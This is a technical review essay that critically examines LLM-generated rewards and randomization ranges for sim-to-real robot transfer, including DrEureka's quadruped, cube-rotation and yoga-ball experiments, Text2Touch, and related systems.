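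Within the RAPP limits, these searches reached 1.46 and 1.28 m/s. Ma and colleagues consider the comparison generous to the searches, which learn from hardware results between rounds while GPT-4 does not. But picking the best of GPT-4's configurations also takes sixteen sets of hardware tests, so the searches should be compared with its best result, 1.83 m/s. Sixteen is also very few for a numerical search that must set both ends of thirteen ranges. The result shows that GPT-4's proposals work well when only a few trials are possible. The numerical methods might do as well with hundreds of trials, though few laboratories would want to run that many. GPT-4's approach also took about 3 hours, compared with 10 for the cross-entropy search and 20 for Bayesian optimisation, and it did not need a robot to test intermediate configurations.

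Without RAPP, the cross-entropy search failed completely. It started from the simulator's defaults with a variance of 1 for every parameter, so most of its samples for joint armature would have been far too large. The initial policy tolerated armature values only up to 0.01.

### Motor faults and the question of memory

GPT-4 had the same problem without RAPP. When the prompt gave only the names of the parameters, 15 of the 16 resulting policies were jerky and dangerous on the real Go1. Many immediately triggered the fault that cuts power to the motors. When the prompt gave the generic search ranges, 15 of 16 policies were again jerky and dangerous. Those ranges allow the centre of mass to shift by as much as 10 metres on a robot less than a metre long.

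Ma and colleagues scored each of these failures as 0 m/s and 0 m, so the averages of 0.09 and 0.08 m/s match what fifteen zeros and one good result would give, and do not describe slow walking. When the prompt contained no ranges, the one working policy must have run at about 1.4 m/s, faster than the average for the human design, and covered the full five metres.

Training curves show that the ranges GPT-4 chose without RAPP made the task hard to learn even in simulation. The motor faults on the robot are therefore weak evidence about the reality gap, and even weaker evidence about the reward, because the same reward worked with better ranges.

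Ma and colleagues use this failure to address possible data leakage. The human-designed ranges for the Go1 are in public code, and GPT-4 may have seen them in training. They argue that if GPT-4 had memorised these ranges, it should have produced reasonable ones even when the prompt gave no limits. It did not, so they conclude that leakage does not appear in their evaluation.

The failure makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it does not rule out leakage. The public code had no ranges for the four joint parameters that Ma and colleagues added, so GPT-4 could have remembered the human ranges for the other parameters and still had to guess these four. RAPP's limit for two of them was 0.01, so even a seemingly modest guess, such as 0 to 0.5, could have spoiled the policy. A model might also remember the human ranges only partly, and reproduce them more reliably once RAPP's limits had narrowed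 the possibilities. A more direct test would drop the four added parameters from the prompt and compare GPT-4's remaining ranges with the human ones.

The argument also covers only the randomization ranges. The human-written reward was public too, and these ablations all used a reward GPT-4 had already produced, so they cannot show whether GPT-4 drew on the human one. A later task in the same paper, balancing on a yoga ball, is better evidence that the method can work without a published answer, because no earlier reward or randomization existed for it.

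The failure shows that GPT-4 could not set these ranges from its general knowledge of physics alone. It also needed the scale of each parameter from the simulator.

### Ranges informed by the real world

Later systems have extended the automation, and some have added the real-world information that RAPP lacks. *AURA* (Zhu, Tanaka and Hong, 2025) divides the work among several agents based on GPT-4.1. From a user's request, the agents plan a series of training stages, each with its own reward, randomization and training settings. Software checks the files for errors before training begins, and after each stage another agent reads the results and may adjust the next stage. A database stores earlier designs and users' assessments of the trained policies, including policies that ran on hardware. Real-world experience can therefore influence later randomization ranges, but only through users'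 reports.

Zhu and colleagues tested on a physical humanoid 0.6 m tall. They asked for a policy that could walk outdoors, and AURA produced four training stages that went from flat ground with little randomization to rough ground with heavy randomization and strong pushes. The robot walked outdoors at 0.18 m/s. It recovered from sideways pushes of up to 0.38 m/s and stayed upright when someone pushed it off a platform 50 mm high.

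This shows that LLM-written rewards and ranges can together yield a working humanoid controller. Zhu and colleagues also claim that AURA can exceed manually tuned strategies in real deployments. But they describe the hardware tests as qualitative, and they don't report the number of trials or any result for a human-designed policy on the same robot. Their quantitative comparisons with human-designed rewards were in simulation.

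*HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a newer system whose agents build the simulated task, write the reward, set up the randomization and run the training. One agent checks that each randomized value takes effect in the simulator and changes again after a reset, which guards against ranges that exist in the code but do nothing. To prepare for transfer, a user supplies recorded motions of the real robot, and HARBOR searches for the physics parameters that best reproduce them. It then uses human feedback to adjust ranges such as object mass and starting position.

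The team tested policies from four simulators on four tasks with real robot arms. Two of the tasks needed a pair of arms or a many-fingered hand. The team ran each policy ten times on the real robot. The table gives success in simulation, then on the robot.

| Task | IsaacLab | ManiSkill | Genesis | MJLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cubes | 88.5% → 50% | 93.6% → 60% | 93.5% → 60% | 22.1% → 10% |
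| Put a cube in a drawer | 93.9% → 60% | 64.8% → 40% | 78.1% → 40% | 12.2% → 0% |
| Lift a box with two arms | 100% → 80% | 100% → 80% | 94.4% → 80% | 100% → 20% |
| Grasp with a robot hand | 96.7% → 90% | 93.2% → 70% | 97.0% → 70% | 0% → 0% |

In box lifting, policies from IsaacLab and MJLab both succeeded every time in simulation, but on the robot the IsaacLab policy succeeded in eight of ten trials and the MJLab policy in two. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck, even with so few trials. Li, Jin and colleagues attribute MJLab's generally weaker results mainly to its physics, because it was difficult for HARBOR to find parameters there that gave stable control. They did not repeat the hardware trials without the recorded motions or the randomization, so the table cannot show how much either one helped.

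Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DexSim2Real*, did run that kind of ablation. They used photographs as their source of real-world information, and they describe no LLM-written reward, so their results bear only on the choice of ranges. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, compares a simulated picture with photographs of the real set-up and rates its realism from 1 to 10. A numerical search then adjusts the distribution of lighting, texture, camera position, friction and mass to maximise

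$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[s(\xi)\big]+\lambda\,H(\mathcal{T})$$

where $s$ is the realism score and $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. Without the entropy term, the search could settle on a single realistic setting and lose the benefit of randomizing.

The weight $\lambda$ controls how wide the randomization is, so varying it tests the trade-off between narrow and wide ranges. Average success rose from 71.6% with no entropy term to 74.1% at a weight of 0.1 and 78.2% at 0.3, then fell to 76.8% at 0.5 and 72.3% at 0.7. Zeng and colleagues chose 0.3 from this comparison and reported the same 78.2% as their main result, which probably overstates the method's performance a little.

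Their robot was a Franka arm with a sixteen-joint Allegro hand and touch sensors in the fingertips. It attempted six tasks, including inserting a peg, turning a cube in its fingers and pouring, and two people judged each attempt without knowing which method had produced the policy. Hand-tuned ranges with an otherwise standard method averaged 45.2%. The team's own implementation of DrEureka, in which a language model picks the ranges from text alone, averaged 65.1%. This result is useful because it comes from outside DrEureka's team and covers a different robot and different tasks.

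The full system also had a new policy design and training schedule, so the further gain from 65.1% to 78.2% does not isolate the benefit of showing the model photographs. In ablations that kept the rest of the system the same, Zeng and colleagues found that success fell to 65.8% with hand-tuned ranges and to 67.1% when the same search used random numbers instead of GPT-4V's ratings. The ratings therefore seem to account for about eleven points. Zeng and colleagues also report that friction moved closer to measured values, but it is less clear how the ratings achieved this, since a still picture shows very little about how slippery an object is.

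The full system's reported success rates also don't match the number of trials. For each task, Zeng and colleagues describe 50 trials for each of three training seeds, or 150 in all, so every rate should be a whole number of successes out of 150, but none of the six is. The 92.3% for picking up and placing objects, for example, falls between 138 successes (92.0%) and 139 (92.7%). Discarded trials or further averaging might be the reason, but until someone explains the mismatch, differences of a few percentage points in these results deserve little weight.

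## What happens when the simulator is known to get the physics wrong?

In two of DrEureka's three tasks, Ma and colleagues knew of a specific flaw in the simulator. When a robot hand turned a cube, the simulator sometimes produced extreme readings of the cube's spin speed. When the Go1 balanced on a yoga ball, the simulator modelled the soft, hollow ball as solid. Domain randomization cannot repair either flaw directly, because it only varies parameters the simulator already has. Both tasks still produced policies that worked on hardware.

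### The cube's false speed readings

The LEAP hand is a low-cost robot hand with three fingers, a thumb and sixteen joints. Its task was to turn a cube in its palm as far as possible in 20 seconds. The policy received the current and recent joint angles but not the cube's position, and it sent new target angles 20 times a second.

Ma and colleagues do not explain where the extreme readings came from. The reward code uses a speed calculated from the change in the cube's orientation between steps, so a sudden jolt would register as a very fast spin. The simulator might cause such jolts if it allows a finger and the cube to overlap and then forces them apart, but this is a guess.

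If the reward were simply the measured speed, a single false reading of 100 radians per second would earn as much as turning the cube steadily at 0.25 rad/s for the full 20 seconds. The policy might then learn to jam the cube against a finger. To prevent this, the prompt asked for a speed of around 0.25 rad/s and added that faster was acceptable. GPT-4 wrote

$$R_{\text{cube}} = \min\{s(\omega_z),\,2.5\} - 3\lVert v\rVert - 5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{cube dropped}] - 0.2\lVert q-q_0\rVert$$

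$$s(\omega)=\begin{cases}\omega & \text{if } \omega\le 0.25\\[2pt] 0.25+\big(1-e^{\,0.25-\omega}\big) & \text{if } \omega>0.25\end{cases}$$

where $\omega_z$ is the cube's measured spin, $v$ is its velocity across the palm or away from it, and $q-q_0$ is how far the joints have moved from their starting angles.

Above 0.25 rad/s, the exponential shrinks towards zero as the spin increases, so $s$ levels off at 1.25 and the cap of 2.5 never takes effect. The code also defines a coefficient for penalising angular velocity but never uses it. Neither affects training, so nothing in the search favoured removing them, but someone checking the code for safety could easily think that the cap limits $s$.

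The human-written reward limits its spin term more strictly. It clips the measured speed to between −0.25 and 0.25, then multiplies the result by 1.25. The table compares both rewards with one that equals the measured speed. The readings of ±100 are illustrative.

| Measured spin (rad/s) | Speed alone | GPT-4's spin term | Human-written spin term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
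| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| −100 | −100 | −100 | −0.31 |

With GPT-4's term, a false reading adds at most as much reward as five steps at the target speed, so the policy gains little by causing one. But the term doesn't limit penalties in the same way. A false reading of −100 subtracts 100 from the reward, twenty times the penalty for dropping the cube. This wouldn't encourage an exploit, but it could add a lot of noise to training.

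Ma and colleagues write that the policy gets no explicit reward for turning the cube faster than 0.25 rad/s, and that faster rotation comes from greater stability and consistency. But their published code does reward it, since doubling the speed from 0.25 to 0.5 rad/s raises the spin term from 0.25 to 0.47. The fitness function does cap the measured spin at 0.25 rad/s, as the human-written reward does, before adding it up over the run. Turning the cube faster than that therefore did not raise a policy's score in the search.

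### How far the real hand turned the cube

Ma and colleagues measured the total rotation on the real hand and how long the hand held the cube, up to the 20-second limit. The figures are means and standard deviations.

| Design | Rotation (rad) | Time before dropping the cube (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward and ranges | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 20.0 ± 0.0 |
| GPT-4's reward, best of 16 configurations | 9.39 ± 4.15 | 20.0 ± 0.0 |
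| GPT-4's reward, average of 16 | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 16.3 ± 6.3 |

A full turn is about 6.28 radians, so the best configuration turned the cube one and a half turns and the human design about half a turn. The best result is 2.9 times the human one, or 190% more, though the paper describes it as "nearly 300% more" rotation and others often repeat that figure. The average configuration turned the cube 44% farther than the human design.

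Even the 190% figure slightly overstates the method's performance, because it comes from choosing the best of sixteen configurations after testing them all on the hand. The results also varied a great deal. Ma and colleagues say the task leaves so little room for error that policies tend to do either very well or very badly. If all sixteen configurations were equally good and each average came from three runs, luck alone would put the best average at roughly 8 radians.

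The average configuration was also worse at holding on to the cube. The prompt specified that the cube should stay in the palm, and the human design never dropped it within the 20 seconds. The two rewards may explain part of the difference. GPT-4's reward deducts 5 for a drop, which equals the maximum spin reward for four steps. The human-written reward deducts 10, which equals the maximum for 32 steps because its spin reward has a much lower ceiling. GPT-4's reward therefore creates a stronger incentive to risk a drop for speed.

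The human design's reward also gave the policy no reason to turn the cube more than 5 radians in 20 seconds, because its spin term stops rising at 0.25 rad/s, yet the designs were compared on how far the cube turned. They used different randomization ranges too, and Ma and colleagues did not test either reward with the other's ranges on this task. The hardware result shows that GPT-4's reward and randomization together can produce a policy that turns a real cube well, but not how much the reward contributed.

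Randomization probably did little to overcome the false readings. Varying the cube's friction and weight might change how often the readings occur, but each one would still raise the score if the reward were speed alone. Limiting the reward for each reading dealt with that problem, but people had to notice the fault and put a sensible speed in the prompt.

### A rigid ball in simulation and a soft one on the floor

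The yoga-ball task had no such simple fix, because the flaw affected the motion itself. In *DribbleBot*, Ji, Margolis and Agrawal (2023) had trained a Go1 to dribble a soccer ball, and Ma and colleagues adapted the DribbleBot simulation so that the robot stood on a larger ball. The real ball, 34 inches (86 cm) across, dented under the robot's feet and sprang back, which the simulated ball could not do.

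GPT-4's reward for the task adds four terms:

$$R_{\text{ball}} = 1.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[z\ge 2r]\,e^{(z-2r)/7} + 2\,\operatorname{mean}_i\big(e^{-d_i/5}\big) - \operatorname{mean}\lvert a_t-a_{t-1}\rvert - 0.3\,\operatorname{mean}\lvert a_t\rvert$$

Here $z$ is the height of the robot's body, $r$ is the ball's radius, and $d_i$ is the distance from foot $i$ to the top of the ball. The last two terms, averaged over the joints, penalise abrupt and large commands. This version follows the published code, because the paper's table of formulas leaves out the averages.

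The first two terms are nearly constant while the robot is on the ball, although they look like detailed guidance on posture. Raising the body 30 cm above the $2r$ threshold increases the height term only from 1.50 to 1.57. If every foot slides from 20 cm to 50 cm away from the top of the ball, the second term drops by only 0.11. Keeping the body above $2r$ matters much more, since falling below it loses at least 1.5 per step.

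The fitness function gives 1 for every step of the run, so it measures how long the robot stays up. The reward is therefore close to the fitness function with added penalties for rough control.

Those penalties seem to have mattered. Ma and colleagues published the training records for two successive rewards from this search. In the second, GPT-4 raised the weight on smooth commands from 0.1 to 0.5 and rewrote the height term. At the end of training, simulated runs averaged about 240 steps with the first reward and about 900 with the second. The average change in command per step, calculated by dividing the recorded penalties by their weights and by the length of the runs, fell from about 3.0 to 1.8. Smoother control and longer balance therefore went together, but because both terms changed at once, the records cannot show which change lengthened the runs.

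GPT-4 then chose ranges for sixteen physical parameters, after a prompt that described the difference between the simulated ball and the real one. Five of them concern the ball:

| Parameter | RAPP limits | GPT-4's range |
|---|---|---|
| Mass (kg) | 0.5 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Friction | 0.1 to 3 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Restitution | 0 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Drag | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Speed of random pushes (m/s) | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

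According to GPT-4's explanation, varying restitution, or bounciness, could stand in for the unpredictability of a ball that deforms. This is only partly right, because a steel ball can have high restitution without denting visibly, whereas a yoga ball flattens under each foot, which changes where the foot presses and how the ball rolls. No combination of values in the table makes the simulated ball flatten this way. The warning about softness also did not lead to unusually wide ranges. The ranges for the ball cover between 40% and 69% of what RAPP allowed, much like those GPT-4 generated for running.

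Besides using randomization, Ma and colleagues calculated motor torque with a neural network from Ji and colleagues that was trained on logged data from the real robot. The network may have contributed as much to the transfer as anything GPT-4 chose.

### Why the robot stayed up longer on the real ball

The robot stayed on the ball for an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation (standard deviation 5.2) and 15.4 seconds in the laboratory (standard deviation 4.2), a transfer gap of −4.7 seconds.

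Ma and colleagues attribute the shorter simulated time to the wide range of physical conditions and the disturbances in the simulation, so it does not mean that the simulator was too pessimistic about yoga balls. In GPT-4's published configuration, even the weakest push on the robot or the ball was 0.1 m/s. The laboratory trials used one robot and one ball, with no mention of deliberate pushes. A fair comparison would run the policy in the simulator without pushes, using the real ball's mass and size. Measured that way, the transfer gap might well be positive.

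The leash complicates the comparison further. For safety, a person stood in the middle of the room and held a leash strapped loosely to the robot, which kept the ball within a metre. The person held the leash level with the robot's centre of mass so that it could not support any of the robot's weight.

A level line can still help a robot balance by pulling sideways. For a body tipping over its feet, a horizontal pull at the centre of mass cancels a lean of angle $\theta$ when it equals the body's weight times $\tan\theta$, which is about 5% of the weight for a lean of 3 degrees. A pull at the wrong moment could also drag the robot off the ball. The line may have been slack most of the time, but the published results do not include its tension or how often it tightened.

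Outdoors, the robot stayed on the ball for over four minutes, with controls limiting its speed. It walked on grass, pavements and wooden bridges, and kept its balance when someone kicked the ball and as the ball deflated. The project's web page, *Language Model Guided Sim-To-Real Transfer*, includes an uncut five-minute video and also shows several falls.

These runs are demonstrations. Ma and colleagues give no number of attempts or average time, so the runs show what the robot can do but not how often. They are also hard to reconcile with the laboratory average, because a robot that typically lasts 15 seconds, give or take four, would almost never last four minutes by luck. Something about the conditions must have differed, perhaps the speed limit, the extra space or the rule for ending a laboratory trial.

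### When randomization can stand in for missing physics

A policy trained on a rigid ball can work on a soft one if the difference feels to the robot like a disturbance it has learned to handle. In symbols, the real motion is

$$x_{t+1} = f_\xi(x_t,a_t) + d_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the robot and ball, $f_\xi$ is the simulator's prediction with parameter values $\xi$, and $d_t$ is whatever the simulator leaves out. Randomization varies $\xi$, and random pushes act as a crude substitute for $d_t$. On the yoga ball, $d_t$ includes the sag and rebound of the surface. If these are small, the robot can correct for them at the next step, much as it corrects for a push.

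*Circus ANYmal* (Shi, Homberger and colleagues, 2020) had already used this approach, without an LLM, to train a four-legged robot to balance and turn a light ball with its limbs. Training included random forces and randomized many physical properties, and the policy worked on the real robot without adjustment. The yoga-ball result therefore adds to existing evidence that randomization can make up for a rough model of a ball. How much randomization contributed in DrEureka is unknown, because Ma and colleagues did not repeat the task without it or with a simpler motor model.

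Random pushes are a poor substitute for missing forces that depend on what the robot has just done. On a very springy surface, the rebound from each step meets the next, so the errors can build up in time with the gait. In *Riding the Wave*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a humanoid robot on a trampoline. They modelled the trampoline as a stretched grid of small masses joined by springs, so the simulated surface keeps moving after a foot leaves it.

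In simulation, policies trained on this surface stayed standing in at least 98.7% of trials with pushes of 0.3 m/s. Policies trained on rigid ground transferred poorly to it, as did policies trained with softer contact settings, which let a foot sink in but do not model a surface that moves as a whole. The successful policies had trained with only one value for the springs' stiffness, yet a single policy could cope with 0.35 to 2.8 times that value. Modelling the surface's structure correctly made it unnecessary here to randomize its stiffness.

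The same approach worked on a real trampoline, where the humanoid recovered from kicks, jumped repeatedly and stepped onto it from a rigid platform without further training. The human-written reward had no term specific to elastic ground. Zhu, Li and colleagues attribute the new behaviour to the simulated surface, so rewriting the reward would have been the wrong response if a policy trained on rigid ground had fallen on the trampoline.

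A firm yoga ball is probably closer to rigid than a trampoline is. This may be why a rigid model was good enough for the Go1, and the deflating-ball video suggests that the policy could tolerate a somewhat softer ball. It is less clear how soft a surface can be before a rigid model fails. *MILD* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls randomizing a simulator's built-in contact settings "fundamentally limited" for ground that yields, because a large foot sinks unevenly and the force varies across the sole. It instead divides the foot into 154 small elements and calculates the force on each. *GM-Loco* (2026) similarly argues that randomizing rigid contact does not capture how sand behaves. Both groups propose a better contact model, so they have a reason to stress the weaknesses of the simpler approach. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that robots have crossed grass and sand with policies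 trained on randomized rigid terrain.

The effect of simulator errors depends on the task as well as the surface. A balancing robot gets constant feedback and can keep correcting itself, but a robot kicking a ball cannot affect the ball's path after it leaves the foot. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Precise Soccer Shooting Skills using a Quadrupedal Robot* (2022) trained its shot-planning policy first with a rigid simulated ball and then on the real robot, because the real ball deformed in ways that were difficult to simulate. Randomization might have made the shots less sensitive to the ball's softness, but the policy could not have learned from it where a particular soft ball would go.

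Apart from the false speed readings, the LEAP hand also has physics that the simulator leaves out. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) describes ten trials in which a real LEAP hand turned a cube to a series of target positions. The cube sometimes became wedged between the fingers and the palm, and the policy stalled. Less often, the index finger and thumb locked together, which the paper attributes to flex in the inexpensive hardware. Training randomized the robot's parameters and the cube's mass and friction, but if the simulated fingers were made of rigid parts, as is usual, none of those settings would have let them bend.

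## What have other robots trained or steered by LLM-written rewards shown?

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to set the reward for a real robot arm a year before DrEureka. A planning program used that reward to work out the arm's motion step by step, without a trained policy.

### Replanning while the robot moves

GPT-4 does not write this reward from scratch. Yu and colleagues supplied a list of standard terms, each of which measures how far some quantity is from a target. The reward is

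$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the error in one quantity, $\psi_i$ holds its target, $n_i$ turns the error into a cost, and $w_i$ is the weight. To make a four-legged robot raise its body, for example, GPT-4 sets a target height, and the error is the actual height minus that target. GPT-4 first describes the motion in words by filling in a template, and then writes code that sets the targets and weights.

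A model-predictive controller uses this reward directly. At each control step it takes the robot's current state $s_t$ and searches for the best short sequence of actions:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_H}\ \sum_{k=0}^{H} R(\hat s_k,a_k),\qquad \hat s_0=s_t,\quad \hat s_{k+1}=f(\hat s_k,a_k)$$

Here $f$ is the simulator and $\hat s_k$ is a state it predicts. The robot carries out the start of the plan, the controller reads the new state, and the search begins again.

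DrEureka uses the simulator and the reward only before deployment, whereas the controller in Language to Rewards uses both to replan throughout the motion. Simulator errors therefore affect every plan, but each new plan also corrects for earlier errors because it starts from where the robot and the objects actually are.

Suppose the simulator underestimates friction and the controller plans to push a box 10 cm. If the box moves only 80% as far as predicted, it stops 2 cm short. The next push leaves it 0.4 cm short, so replanning removes most of the error. But if the planned push is too weak to overcome the real friction, the box does not move. The controller then starts from the same state with the same wrong physics, so it will probably plan the same weak push again.

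A trained policy also reacts to the real state through its sensors, but its responses are fixed once training ends. Its advantage is that training can cover a range of friction values, while this controller plans with one simulated version of the world.

Replanning also lets a person change the reward during the motion. In one simulated example, a user asked a four-legged robot to stand up and do a moonwalk. GPT-4's first attempt was wrong, so the user explained that the robot should walk backwards while swinging its feet as if going forwards, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward. Across 17 simulated tasks, the system handled about 90%, compared with 50% for a method in which the LLM combined ready-made skills.

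Yu and colleagues tested pushing and grasping objects with a real robot arm on a mobile base. The simulator provides every object's position, but the real robot has to estimate it. An image detector found each object, the system fitted a box around the matching points from a depth camera, and a printed marker gave the table's position. Errors in these estimates would also affect each plan.

In simulation, the planner had found fast, dexterous movements that real hardware could not carry out, so Yu and colleagues wrote an extra reward term for the real robot. It penalises hand speeds above 0.3 and joint speeds above 0.7 (presumably in metres and radians per second) and discourages fast object movement. It also encourages keeping the gripper open far from an object and closing it nearby. DrEureka later handled the same problem by prompting GPT-4 for steady motion and having it write the reward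 terms.

The arm completed both tasks on video, but Yu and colleagues don't report the number of attempts or a success rate. Their test shows that a reward whose targets come from an LLM can control a real arm. It is weaker evidence about whether GPT-4 captured what grasping requires, because a person had specified when the gripper should close.

### Turning objects by touch

Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a much more informative comparison in *Text2Touch*. They trained a robot hand on rewards from several LLMs and on a human-written reward, kept the rest of the method the same, and tested the resulting policies on the same hardware. They also added touch sensing. Earlier systems, including Text2Reward, in which an LLM writes the whole reward as a program, had relied on vision or joint sensing in their real-world tests.

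Their robot was a four-fingered Allegro Hand with soft fingertip sensors that use small cameras to detect contact. It had to hold an object off the palm and rotate it about a chosen axis, with the palm facing up or down. In simulation, each time the object reaches a target orientation, the target rotates slightly further. The fitness function counts the targets reached before the hand fails or 30 seconds pass.

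The search followed Eureka, with five rounds of four candidate rewards. Fully training a policy takes 8 billion simulation steps, too many to run for every candidate, so each was screened with a run of 150 million steps, less than 2% of that. The twenty screening runs took about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics card, and a full training run took another twelve hours. Short runs favour rewards that improve a policy quickly, which may not be the ones that produce the best policy after full training.

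The Text2Touch environment has more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in the original Eureka examples, and the LLMs often got their names or types wrong. Field and colleagues therefore listed every variable and its type in the prompt. Eureka had added a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the LLM wrote, whereas Text2Touch provides a success bonus and a penalty for early failure as variables that the LLM can scale to suit its other reward terms.

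Tests of each change used five LLMs and 2,000 reward functions in all. The best policies managed more than five turns per episode with the adjustable bonus and penalty, but less than a fifth of a turn without them. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash failed without the list of variables, while Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well with or without it.

Even with both changes, most models failed often. GPT-4o had a "solve rate" (the share of episodes with more than one success) of 84%, while the others had rates between 10% and 31%. Field and colleagues acknowledge that the LLMs still frequently write rewards that never produce a working policy.

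### What the touch rewards contain

DeepSeek-R1's best reward simplifies to

$$R = 1.2\big(e^{-5d}+e^{-3.5\theta}\big) + 1.2\tanh(6c) - 0.015\,m^{1.2} + 35B$$

where $d$ is the average distance between matching points on the object and on its target pose, $\theta$ is the angle still to turn, $c$ is the share of touching fingertips with good contact, $m$ is the number of contacts with other parts of the hand, and $B$ is the success bonus. The human-written reward takes 66 variables and 111 lines of code. The best LLM-written rewards take between 5 and 12 variables and between 24 and 43 lines. Their values also correlate only weakly with the human reward's, at 0.30 to 0.47, so the LLMs probably did not reproduce it from memory.

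People wrote the code that computes $B$, and it uses the same event that the fitness function counts. Field and colleagues did not tell the LLMs the exact conditions for success. They note that DeepSeek-R1 used the points on the object much as the fitness function does, without having seen that function. But the code in the prompt showed that the bonus depends on those points and on a success tolerance, which was a strong hint.

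GPT-4o's reward depends on the bonus even more. Its orientation term is supposed to increase as the object approaches the target angle. The published code calculates it as

$$0.3\,e^{-3\lVert q\rVert}$$

where $q$ is a quaternion, a set of four numbers that represents the rotation between the object and its target. A quaternion that represents a rotation always has length 1, whatever the angle. The term is therefore stuck at about 0.015 and gives the policy no information about orientation. A comment in the code shows that GPT-4o had increased the term's scaling factor during the search, which changes the constant but does not repair the term.

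The other terms reward keeping the object in position and touching it well, so only the success bonus, which GPT-4o multiplied by 25, directly rewards turning it. The policy still learned to turn objects and did so on the real hand. So a reward can pass a hardware test even when the term meant to express the main goal has no effect.

None of the three LLM-written rewards whose policies were run on the robot penalises motor torque, energy use or abrupt commands. The human-written reward penalises torque and mechanical work, as well as unusual hand poses and fast movement of the object. Unlike DrEureka's safety instruction, the prompts did not ask for steady motion. The missing penalties may have mattered less for the hand than for the Go1, because dropping the object ends the simulated episode, so a policy that moves carelessly loses future reward even if no term penalises the motion.

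### From the simulated hand to the real one

The reward is used to train a "teacher" policy, which receives information that only the simulator has, such as the object's exact orientation, mass and size. Field and colleagues record the teacher's behaviour and train a "student" policy to copy its actions from joint and touch readings alone. Only the student runs on the real hand, where it sends commands 20 times a second without further training.

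The reward affects the real hand through two stages of learning, so a good reward could still fail on the hand if the student copied its teacher badly. Field and colleagues took the training settings, the sequence of targets and the teacher-student method from AnyRotate, an earlier system built around the human-written reward, which should, if anything, favour the human reward.

They selected three LLM-written rewards before testing on hardware: Gemini's because it produced the most rotation in simulation, GPT-4o's because it had a high solve rate, and DeepSeek's because its episodes were long. The hardware trials used ten household objects, including a plastic apple, a tin and a rubber duck. The table gives the average number of full rotations per trial.

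| Palm and rotation axis | Human-written | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, z | 1.42 | 2.34 | 2.12 | 2.45 |
| Down, z | 0.96 | 1.67 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Up, y | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Down, y | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1.78 |
| Up, x | 1.23 | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Down, x | 0.65 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.37 |
| Average time before the trial ended (s) | 20.0 | 20.7 | 23.8 | 25.1 |

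All three LLM-written rewards beat the human-written one on average. Their mean improvement in rotation was about 29%, which is a fairer estimate of what an LLM-written reward adds here than the 38% Field and colleagues highlight, because that figure comes from DeepSeek's reward, the best of the three.

The advantage is also uneven. Each LLM-written reward does worse than the human one in at least two of the six conditions, and all three do slightly worse when the palm faces up and the object turns about the y axis. Much of the overall gain comes from the first row. Without it, GPT-4o's lead over the human reward shrinks from 19% to 5%, although Gemini and DeepSeek stay more than 20% ahead. The averages come without standard deviations or the number of repeats per object, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

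The student policies rotated objects much less on the real hand than in simulation, where they averaged between 2.4 and 2.7 turns on shapes they had not trained with. The real average was lower by about 1.4 turns for the human, GPT-4o and Gemini rewards, and by about 1.1 for DeepSeek. These differences are only a rough measure of the transfer gap, because the real objects were different from the simulated ones.

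Simulated performance was also a poor predictor of which reward would work best on the robot. Among the five LLMs' best teachers, DeepSeek's turned objects the least in simulation, but its student turned them the most on the real hand. Field and colleagues would have missed DeepSeek's reward if they had tested only the one with the highest simulated score.

The stability results also reversed between simulation and the real hand. The human-written reward produced the policies that held objects longest in simulation, but its policy had the shortest average trials on the real hand. Field and colleagues suggest that the LLM-written rewards led to faster movement, which made those policies sensitive to small changes in contact. This sometimes caused failures in the simulator, where contact between rigid bodies is abrupt. The real sensors give smoother signals, so the same sensitivity may have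 helped the policies respond to a slip early enough to regrasp.

This explanation is plausible but untested, and judging by the averages, speed probably contributed little of the gain. In rotation per unit of time, DeepSeek's teacher was about 27% faster than the human reward's teacher in simulation, but its student was only about 10% faster on the real hand. Most of the student's advantage there came from holding the object longer. Retraining the policies with softer simulated contact would test the explanation. If it is right, the human-written reward should lose its advantage in stability.

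The intended behaviour in these trials was to keep turning an object without dropping it, and rotation and holding time measure that fairly directly. These metrics do not measure how hard the fingers squeezed or how much the motors strained. An owner would care about both, and the human-written reward at least addresses motor strain.

### A trot rather than just forward motion

Speed alone cannot show whether a robot moves in the requested way. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that should trot but pulls itself along with its front legs while dragging its hind legs. A reward for forward motion would give this gait a high score, just as DrEureka's fitness function favoured the Go1's dragging gait.

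They define the mismatch between the behaviour and the user's intention as

$$\Delta_H(r;T) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[d_H(\tau,T)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the task, $\tau$ is one run of the trained policy, and $d_H$ measures how far that run departs from what the user wanted. No one has a formula for $d_H$, so ROOT uses a video model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a substitute. It watches each simulated robot from several angles and describes what is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then uses the descriptions, along with a record of all earlier attempts, to choose a previous reward and revise it. At the end, ROOT picks the policy whose recorded description best matches the request, rather than the one with the highest fitness score.

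This feedback seems to help in simulation. Across three unusual gaits, average accuracy was 51% for the full system, 11% without the record of earlier attempts, and 2% without both that record and the video feedback. Sadikoglu and colleagues did not test removing only the video feedback, so its contribution to the full system is unclear.

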